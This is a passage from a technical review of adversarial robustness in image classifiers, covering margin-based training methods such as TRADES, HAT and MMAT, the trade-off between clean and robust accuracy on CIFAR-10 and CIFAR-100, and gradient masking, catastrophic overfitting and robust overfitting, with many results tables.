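where m is the predicted, rescaled logit margin. Images with small or negative m influence the choice most. The three coefficients must add up to 1, but they may be negative. A setting called the radius limits the length of the coefficient vector, and so how far the mixture may depart from equal shares.

The coefficient of the clean gradient was negative in nearly every batch after the start of training. At a radius of 1.0, the average coefficients at the best checkpoints were −0.326 for the clean gradient, 0.601 for the attacked gradient and 0.725 for the gradient with perturbed weights. The score includes only attacked images, so it does not directly reward clean accuracy. The complete update still usually pointed partly along the clean gradient, because the other two gradients overlap with it.

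On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, with 28 layers, larger radii gave higher accuracy under PGD but not under AutoAttack:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, radius 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, radius 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, radius 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

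At a radius of 1.0, PGD accuracy is 2.5 points above the AWP baseline, but AutoAttack accuracy is 0.4 points below it. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy grows from 5.4 points for AWP to 9.3 points at a radius of 1.2, probably because the method measures φ on images that PGD has attacked, so the chosen updates mostly improve resistance to PGD. A 34-layer network showed the same pattern, and at a radius of 1.2 its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with plain adversarial training.

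The results on CIFAR-100 are better. At a radius of 0.8, clean accuracy was 57.80%, compared with 53.96% for AWP, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 27.53%, compared with 25.78%. The gain was 1.75 points under AutoAttack and 1.43 points under PGD, so the improvement does carry over to other attacks. All the comparisons use the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set, which probably raises every method's scores a little and favours networks that do well against PGD.

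It is less clear that measuring the response in every batch is worth the extra training time. ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP. When the researchers fixed the coefficients at the averages above and made no measurements during training, the CIFAR-10 network reached 58.35% accuracy under PGD, only 0.6 points less than the full method. They report only clean and PGD accuracy for the fixed mixture.

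## Does a larger margin cost clean accuracy?

A larger margin lowers clean accuracy in most experiments, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the amount of training data. With only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the best robust networks lose six to nine points of clean accuracy. With ten million or more generated images, some lose only about one. Researchers disagree about whether any of this loss is unavoidable. The theorems showing that it is rely on assumptions that may not hold for photographs. The main counterargument proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it.

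### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals η·y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

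With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is far more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves the mean of their average to −0.03·y, and the sign of the average is then correct only 0.13% of the time. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change the prediction. The classifier that averages the weak features has a typical ℓ∞ margin of 0.03, while the one that uses the strong feature has a margin of 1 on the 95% of inputs it classifies correctly. The classifier with the larger margin is almost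 five percentage points less accurate on clean inputs.

No combination of the features can avoid the trade-off. Take an attacked input with label +1 whose strong feature is +1. Its weak features now look exactly like those of label −1, so no classifier can tell it apart from an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong, even though the two need opposite answers. Attacked inputs of this kind make up 95% of their class and the unaltered ones only 5% of theirs, so each point of clean accuracy given up can gain at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. More generally, Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is correct with probability p and the clean error is e, robust accuracy is at most e·p/(1 − p) for any budget of at least 2η.

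| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution, so more training data can't remove it. But it depends on the strong feature being wrong some of the time. If p were 1, that feature alone would give a perfect and robust classifier.

It is unclear how closely photographs resemble this model. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points to human vision as proof that accurate and robust classification is possible, since people label the images and small perturbations don't affect their judgment. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that a network may rely on such features even where a perfect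 robust classifier exists, and would then lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them.

### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

TRADES, which has appeared in several comparisons above, is a training method that lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

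robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right with a margin of at most ε. In the earlier test set of five images, one was misclassified and the others had margins of 2, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255. At ε = 8/255, the natural error is 20%, the boundary error is 40% and the robust error is 60%.

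Neither part has a useful gradient, because each only counts images. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace both with smooth upper bounds. With two classes, let the sign of f(x) be the predicted label. If a correctly classified x lies within ε of the boundary, the budget contains some x′ where f has the opposite sign or is zero, so f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. Now take a decreasing loss S that is never negative and has S(0) = 1, such as S(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)). For every image that counts towards the boundary error, the maximum of S(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) over the budget is at least 1, whatever positive value λ has. The average of this maximum is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. Training minimises the average of

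S(y·f(x)) + max over x′ of S(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

For more than two classes, the corresponding objective is

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where L is a cross-entropy loss. Implementations usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, for the second term.

The second term doesn't involve the true label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. It would be zero for a network that gave every image the same output, and the first term prevents that outcome.

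The split holds for every classifier, so it doesn't by itself show that reducing one error must raise the other. The evidence for a trade-off comes from varying 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
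| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As 1/λ increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses four points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds only six points and loses another five. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only 0.25 points over the whole range. The trade-off therefore also depends on the task, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST is easier.

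### Are the classes too close together?

Some loss of clean accuracy would be unavoidable if images of different classes were so similar that an attacker could turn one into the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a part of ImageNet).

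| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

These figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Two images can be perturbed into the same picture only if the budget is at least half the distance between them. On CIFAR-10, that would take a budget of about 27/255, more than three times the usual one.

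Yang and colleagues then proved that such separation allows a perfect classifier. Their classifier assigns an input to the class that contains the nearest image. Suppose an image is at least 0.212 away from every image of another class, and an attacker moves it by 0.1. It is then at most 0.1 from an image of its own class and at least 0.112 from any image of another class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. If the separation holds for all images of each class and not just those in the dataset, this classifier has 100% clean accuracy and a margin of at least 0.106 everywhere. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent. They add that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution are not separated in this way, because random noise makes them overlap.

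The measurements are convincing for images in these datasets, but separation is easy to achieve in ℓ∞ distance. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 steps out of 255, and two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ that much, even if both show cats. Separation therefore doesn't mean that images of one class lie close together. A new cat image may well be nearer to a known dog image than to any known cat image, and the construction requires knowing every possible image of each class.

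The existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee that training can find it either. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. For any of them, a learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, because the sign of the last input coordinate always gives the label. These two facts don't imply that an algorithm can learn the robust classifier. The paper argues that robust classification needs more data.

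Yang and colleagues' experiments fit that view. They compared several methods' accuracy on training and test images, and measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD. The robust training accuracies below follow from the gaps they report.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean, training | Clean, test | Robust, training | Robust, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 93.81% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
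| TRADES (1/λ = 6) | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

On the training images, adversarial training has hardly any trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The network classifies nearly all of them correctly and resists attacks on more than nine in ten, but it does not achieve this on new images. The result rules out the idea that the network is too small or too simple to be accurate and robust at once, though it is not surprising that a network can fit separated training images.

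If poor generalisation is the problem, standard remedies for it should improve both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, it raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network in the table gained 3.7 points of robust accuracy and 0.2 points of clean accuracy. With adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. All these CIFAR-10 networks remained at least seven points less accurate on clean images than the standard one, so dropout recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

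### Excessive margin

Another explanation is that adversarial training pushes the boundary farther than it needs to. At a budget of 8/255, moving the boundary from 9/255 to 20/255 away from an image in some direction adds no robust accuracy, and may put images of the neighbouring class on the wrong side. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin more than is warranted along certain adversarial directions, and that this hurts accuracy.

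Their remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds a third term to the TRADES loss. As *HALO* (2025) writes it, the loss for one image is

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ · L(f(x + 2δ), ỹ)

The helper example x + 2δ doubles the perturbation δ. Its label ỹ is the class that a separate network, trained in the ordinary way, assigns to x + δ. That network is easy to fool, so ỹ is typically a wrong class. For a picture of a cat and a budget of 8/255, the second term trains the classifier to predict "cat" at 8/255, and the third might train it to predict "dog" at 16/255. The classifier can do both by placing its boundary between those two points.

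To limit excessive margins, MMA and DyART stop pushing the boundary away once an image's margin passes a cutoff, whereas HAT pulls the boundary back. A person would still see a cat in the picture at 16/255, so HAT trains the network to make some errors just outside the budget. This probably lowers robust accuracy at larger budgets, but the results below don't measure that.

The RobustBench leaderboard has two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that allow a fairly close comparison. The networks in each pair have the same design, and both were trained with one million generated images.

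| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, without HAT | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| 18 layers, HAT | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| 28 layers, without HAT | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 28 layers, HAT | 88.16% | 60.97% |

HAT raises clean accuracy by 3.3 points on the smaller network but only 0.8 on the larger one, and robust accuracy barely changes. Different research groups trained the networks in each pair, so other settings may explain part of the gain.

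Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, blame the uniform budget, which can push images with small margins well inside the region of another class. Their method, MMAT, varies the budget by image, as MMA does, but in steps. Misclassified images get no perturbation, and the rest are split into three groups with budgets of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. They first ranked images by margins estimated with DeepFool, but switched to the network's largest logit to save time, since it tended to be higher for images with larger margins.

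MMAT also makes two other changes. It adds a term to the loss that penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class, and it keeps the logits on clean images close to those of a teacher network that was adversarially trained with a budget of 6/255. They compared the methods on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network without extra data:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
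| Adversarial training | 83.50% | 52.69% | 47.67% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 52.90% | 48.33% |
| HAT | 85.95% | 52.49% | 47.28% |
| MMAT | 85.32% | 55.58% | 48.49% |

Compared with adversarial training, HAT again gains clean accuracy, by 2.5 points, but loses 0.4 points under AutoAttack. MMAT gains 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points under AutoAttack. Its lead under PGD is almost three points, so most of it disappears under AutoAttack, the stronger test, as it did for several methods in the previous section.

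The margins Liang and colleagues measured only partly fit their explanation. Of the methods they tested, TRADES had the most images with large margins and nearly the lowest clean accuracy, which supports the idea that excessive margins reduce clean accuracy. But MMAT had both fewer small margins and more large ones than adversarial training, and was still more accurate on clean images. Its advantage therefore can't come simply from making large margins smaller. The teacher network may matter as much, since giving it more influence raised clean accuracy.

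Training on points near the boundary can also help clean accuracy when the points keep their true label. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, save the first misclassified point that PGD reaches before the full perturbation and train on both that point and the final one. This takes one extra forward pass. They added these points to a method that already perturbs the weights and discourages overconfident answers. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.06% to 83.71%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.67% to 50.38%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 5.9 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.5. These figures are averages over five runs, so the clean gains are not noise.

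HAT labels its helper points with a wrong class, whereas Hameed and Buesser use the correct one, and both methods raise clean accuracy by a few points while losing little robustness. Some of the usual loss in clean accuracy is therefore avoidable even without more data. However, all of these networks still have much lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones.

### What more data has done

Training on generated images has made the drop in clean accuracy much smaller still. The table below uses CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench as of April 2026, plus Xu and colleagues' result for DyART without extra data. The boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

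| Network | Generated images | Clean | Robust at 8/255 | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 28 layers | none | 94.78% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 34 layers | none | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1% |
| Most robust without added images, 34 layers | none | 86.10% | 58.09% | 28.0% |
| DyART, 28 layers | none | 85.55% | 54.69% | 30.9% |
| DyART, 28 layers | 10 million | 93.69% | 63.89% | 29.8% |
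| A 2023 entry, 28 layers | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 25.1% |
| Leading entry, 94 layers | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0% |

Clean accuracy has barely improved among networks trained without added images. The most robust of these is 14 points more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues but one point less accurate on clean images. Another has almost the same robust accuracy, 57.81%, and a higher clean accuracy, 88.71%, which is still six points below that of standard training.

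With ten million generated images, DyART's clean accuracy is 1.1 points below the standard network's, down from a gap of nine points. The comparison slightly favors DyART, because the standard network was trained only on the original images and might also have improved with more.

TRADES splits robust error into natural error and boundary error. DyART's natural error fell from 14.5% to 6.3%, but its boundary error fell only from 30.9% to 29.8%, so nearly all of its nine-point gain in robust accuracy came from fewer errors on clean inputs. Networks with more layers and more generated data have lower boundary error, down to 20% in the leading entry, but it is now by far the larger part of robust error.

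The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. A 2021 entry with the same 28-layer design as DyART used 100 million generated images and reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. The 2023 entry in the table used 20 million images from a better generative model, and its accuracy was about five points higher on clean images and four points higher under attack.

These results favour Yang and colleagues' view that the loss of clean accuracy comes largely from limited data and poor generalisation. An early experiment by Tsipras and colleagues had suggested that more data would widen the gap between adversarial and standard training. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but it fell behind standard training as they added images. On CIFAR-10, however, they had no more images than the original training set,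 and the later results come from training sets at least 200 times as large.

Developers still have to choose between clean accuracy and robustness, but the differences are now smaller. DyART is 1.3 points more accurate on clean images than the 2023 entry with the same design, and 3.4 points less robust. Two entries combine a robust 70-layer network with a second network and reach about 95.2% clean accuracy, slightly more than the standard network in the table. Their robust accuracies are 69.71% and 68.06%. A single 70-layer network trained with the same number of generated images has 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy.

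Which network ranks first on the leaderboard also depends on the attack used. A variant of the leading network has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest on the list, but an attack adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second.

There is less evidence for other datasets. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 3.1 points and raised robust accuracy from 7.89% to 82.25%, but the allowed perturbation was about a sixth as large as on CIFAR-10. Researchers are still trying to reconcile clean and robust accuracy by changing the training method, as in *Robust Alignment* (2026). *ExGrad*'s results on CIFAR-100 show that better updates can raise both accuracies at once.

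### When the budget changes the true label

All these robust accuracies are calculated as if the original label were still correct after the attack. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that an attack with a large enough budget can change the true label. A network that still predicts the original label is then counted as robust even though its prediction is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an example that depends on the correct label changing within the attacker's reach. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε, whose correct labels alternate between −1 and +1. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100%, because an attacker with budget ε can always reach a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of 50% on both measures, so it counts as more robust. But the perfect classifier is right to change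 its answer in the neighbouring strip, because the correct label there is different.

Something similar happens in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. After the attack, the weak features are such strong evidence for the other class that an unaltered input with the same values would almost certainly belong to it. In the theorem, the original label still counts as correct. This is usually reasonable for photographs, because people label them by looking and don't notice the weak features. But it also makes the theorem less relevant to photographs, since visible features nearly always determine their labels.

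The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart that a perturbation of at most 8/255 can't turn any image in the dataset into another one from a different class. But a blurry picture of a cat that could almost be a dog may need only a small change to look like a dog, even if the resulting image isn't in the dataset.

These ambiguous images may limit how far robust accuracy can rise. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading network in the table, estimated how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and computation, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. In the same study, people labeled attacked images that had fooled this network. The study estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. If these estimates are right, better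 training could still add about 16 points to the leading network's robust accuracy, but to gain the remaining 10, a network would have to give labels that people looking at the same images would consider wrong.

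## Why do some margin-trained models only appear robust?

A weak attack can overstate a model's robust accuracy. GAIRAT, the large-margin loss and ExGrad at its larger radii all lost much more accuracy than ordinary adversarial training when AutoAttack replaced a simpler gradient attack. All three train with a loss that depends on an attack or an estimate of the distance to the boundary. A network can lower that loss by moving the boundary away from the data or by making the boundary harder to find.

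For example, suppose the attacker may shift an image at 0 by any δ from −1 to 1, and φ = 1 − 2δ, so the boundary is at δ = 0.5. PGD moves right and reaches φ = −1, where the two-class cross-entropy is 1.31. Then an update makes φ rise slightly at first, to 1.01 at δ = 0.1, before it falls to zero, still at δ = 0.5. PGD follows the slope at the image, so it now moves left, where φ falls only to 0.9 within the budget. The training loss drops from 1.31 to 0.34, but the margin is still 0.5.

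In MMA, a hidden boundary can also stop margin training on an image too early, by pushing the image's estimated margin past the threshold while its true margin is still below it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish masking that a network learns from masking that its designer builds in, for instance with a non-differentiable filter or random changes to the input. They found built-in masking in seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference, and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences without built-in masking.

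Margin-trained networks usually have no components that mask gradients, so any masking comes from the learned weights. A defence can therefore depend on masking even if its designers tried to avoid it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that researchers have likened learned masking to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task.

### Saturated and flat losses

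The cross-entropy loss saturates, but the logit margin φ does not. With two classes, the input gradient of the loss is the gradient of φ multiplied by −1/(1 + e^φ). The size of this factor is about 0.000045 at φ = 10, and at φ = 110 it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. PGD in ℓ∞ gets stuck only when the factor rounds to zero, and even then an attack on φ itself still works.

In a flat region, φ itself hardly changes near the image and falls only farther out, so changing the attack's loss doesn't help much. Ding and colleagues found this in the first version of MMA, which trained correctly classified images only at their boundary points. They attacked 50 training and 50 test images with PGD at 8/255, kept the perturbations that failed, and measured φ at nine points between each image and its perturbed copy. The curves were much flatter than those of an adversarially trained network, probably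 because this version of the loss didn't reward a high φ at the image, so φ there could stay close to zero, its value at the boundary.

When Ding and colleagues added the clean loss, most of the curves became steeper and so easier for the training attack to follow. They then checked the trained ℓ∞ networks with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. On 100 test images, SPSA never succeeded where PGD had failed.

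If SPSA does no better than PGD against a model, that is only weak evidence against gradient masking, because a flat loss surface gives both attacks little direction. Masking could therefore be one reason MMA later fell so far behind adversarial training under AutoAttack.

### Rugged losses: the instability of TRADES

On a rugged surface the gradient is large but changes direction over short distances, so each step of an attack can undo the last. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES sometimes produces such a surface by chance. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. The weight on the robust term, β (written 1/λ above), was 3, the batch size was 256 and the learning rate was 0.1. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

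| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD on the logit ratio | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Anyone choosing between the regular and unstable networks by clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is one of the weakest attacks on the regular network but by far the strongest single attack on the unstable one. An attacker who knows the gradients should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so Square Attack's success on the unstable network is strong evidence of gradient masking.

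Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings, with these results at a learning rate of 0.1:

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 unstable | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

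A lower learning rate can prevent instability. At β = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. At β = 1, every run was unstable at every rate tested. Lowering the rate during training didn't prevent the problem at β = 1 either, and three networks trained this way averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD but 4.82% under AutoAttack.

Runs were unstable more often on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3, while on Tiny-ImageNet all three runs were unstable at β = 3. The common choice of β = 6 on CIFAR-10 therefore looks fairly safe. The risk is greatest when lowering β to regain clean accuracy on a harder dataset.

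Li and colleagues point to the robust term in the TRADES loss as the cause. Its attack pushes the outputs on clean and perturbed images apart, and training then pulls them together, without using the label. They suggest that the network overfits to these particular perturbations and settles where gradient attacks can no longer change the logits much. In the run they studied most closely, the problem began at epoch 102, when the weight gradient of the robust term spiked in several batches while that of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady. At the same steps, the direction of the weight gradient changed sharply from one update to the next. In some epochs, the attack even raised the network's accuracy on training images.

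The spikes show where the instability arises, but they come from a single run. A smaller weight on the robust term makes instability more likely, which is odd if this explanation is correct.

Some runs recovered without intervention. In one, clean training accuracy dipped slightly and the signs of masking disappeared, both at epoch 142. Li and colleagues think a difficult batch caused a large update that moved the weights out of the rugged region. To imitate this, they compute a masking score (the first-order stationary condition, explained below) on validation images after each epoch. If the score exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never select a checkpoint with a high score.

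| Runs | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Same seeds as the unstable runs, with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The remedy restores normal results, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the stricter checkpoint selection. In the plotted run, the score returned to normal after the noise, which suggests that the noise itself matters. Adversarial weight perturbation, tried first, did not help.

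### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Training with the one-step fast gradient sign method is much faster than training with multi-step PGD. In Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network took 33 minutes to train with the one-step method and 116 minutes with PGD. But during single-step training, robustness to PGD can suddenly collapse to almost nothing while the network still withstands the one-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), it is most common in single-step training but not confined to it.

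*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the collapse on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat with checkpoints every 100 batches, it fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the one-step training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the boundary. A three-step PGD attack was also misleading, as it made robust accuracy appear to rise to 86%.

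To find out why training doesn't reverse the collapse, Pan used a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness to PGD fell by 69% to 77%. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The early failures had started with smaller logit margins (a median of 1.02, compared with 1.62). The images failed in a similar order in a second run with a different seed.

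*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training images so that the network later responds to it and ignores the rest of the picture. According to the paper, one-step perturbations carry patterns that identify the class, and the network learns a separate pathway that predicts the label from these patterns instead of becoming robust. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, one collapsed network had 80.80% accuracy on clean images and 76.62% under the one-step attack, but 0% under ten steps of PGD.

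After a collapse, accuracy on attacked training images equalled or exceeded accuracy on clean ones, much as in the unstable TRADES run. The two accounts of catastrophic overfitting are compatible, since Zhao and colleagues describe what the network has learned and Pan describes why the loss doesn't correct it. But the evidence for separate pathways is indirect, because it comes from the network's behaviour and gradient patterns.

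Averages over several runs can hide such a collapse. In the *FastAT Benchmark*, a single-step method called ELLE averaged 47.19% under 50 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three seeds. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce this AutoAttack average and spread.

### Robust overfitting in long training

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images after some point in adversarial training but falls on test images. This happens more slowly than masking and doesn't involve it. Robust overfitting probably explains why the networks in the GAIRAT experiments did worse under PGD at the end of training than at their best checkpoints. The boundary does move away from the training images, but this no longer carries over to new ones. Running PGD on held-out images is enough to reveal the overfitting.

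Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network gradually discards features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the logit for "truck" on a picture of a car. Early in training, such features reduce the loss. Once the loss is low, the extra logit for the wrong class makes it harder to reduce the loss further, so the network relies more on features unique to one class, such as the shape of a car's roof. It then has fewer other features to use when an attack disturbs those.

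Researchers measured how much each feature contributed to the correct logit on attacked images, and compared these contributions between classes to see how much they overlapped. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the overlap grew until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had shrunk considerably by the end. Training with perturbations of 2/255 produced less overfitting than training with perturbations of 8/255. When a teacher network supplied labels that gave some probability to similar classes, both the overlap and the robust accuracy held up better. These results support the explanation that losing the overlap makes a model less robust, but they don't prove it, because memorising the training images could reduce both the overlap and the test robustness.

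Other explanations remain possible. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists studies that attribute the problem to particular subsets of adversarial examples, and others that explain it through the stability of training. Overfitting also isn't inevitable in theory. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its training data almost perfectly under attack and still have a small robust test error, if the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation.

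### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients beats one that uses them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

They warn that the list may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers have nevertheless treated it as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise. The main checks in use respond to different problems:

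| Check | Sign of masking | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without gradients | It succeeds on images where PGD fails | Flat regions, or too few queries |
| First-order stationary condition | A high score when the attack ends | Zero gradients, which give a score of zero |
| More steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling | Zero gradients, or a loss that leads to the wrong point |
| Minimum-margin attack | Accuracy well below that under PGD | Flat or rugged φ |

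The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, measures whether an attack has finished its work. If the attack on x ends at x′, the score for an ℓ∞ budget is

FOSC = ε·‖∇ₓL(x′)‖₁ − (x′ − x)·∇ₓL(x′)

The score at x′, the point the attack has reached, is the further rise in the loss that the gradient there predicts within the budget. Take the linear classifier φ(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at (3, 4), with −φ as the loss and an ℓ∞ budget of 2. One PGD step of size 1 lowers φ by 7. The score is then 2·7 − 7 = 7, which is how much further φ can fall. After a second step, the score is zero. On a rugged surface the score stays high, because the attack keeps stopping where the gradient still predicts a higher loss within the budget. In the unstable TRADES run, the score jumped while PGD accuracy barely changed. But a saturated loss also gives a score of zero, even though the attack has not moved.

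Restarts help when only some starting points lead to the boundary. In the example at the start of this section, PGD started from the image itself always fails, but a random start within the budget has a 45% chance of landing to the right of the bump and finding the error. Ten random starts would all miss it only about 0.3% of the time. With thousands of pixels, helpful starting points can be far rarer.

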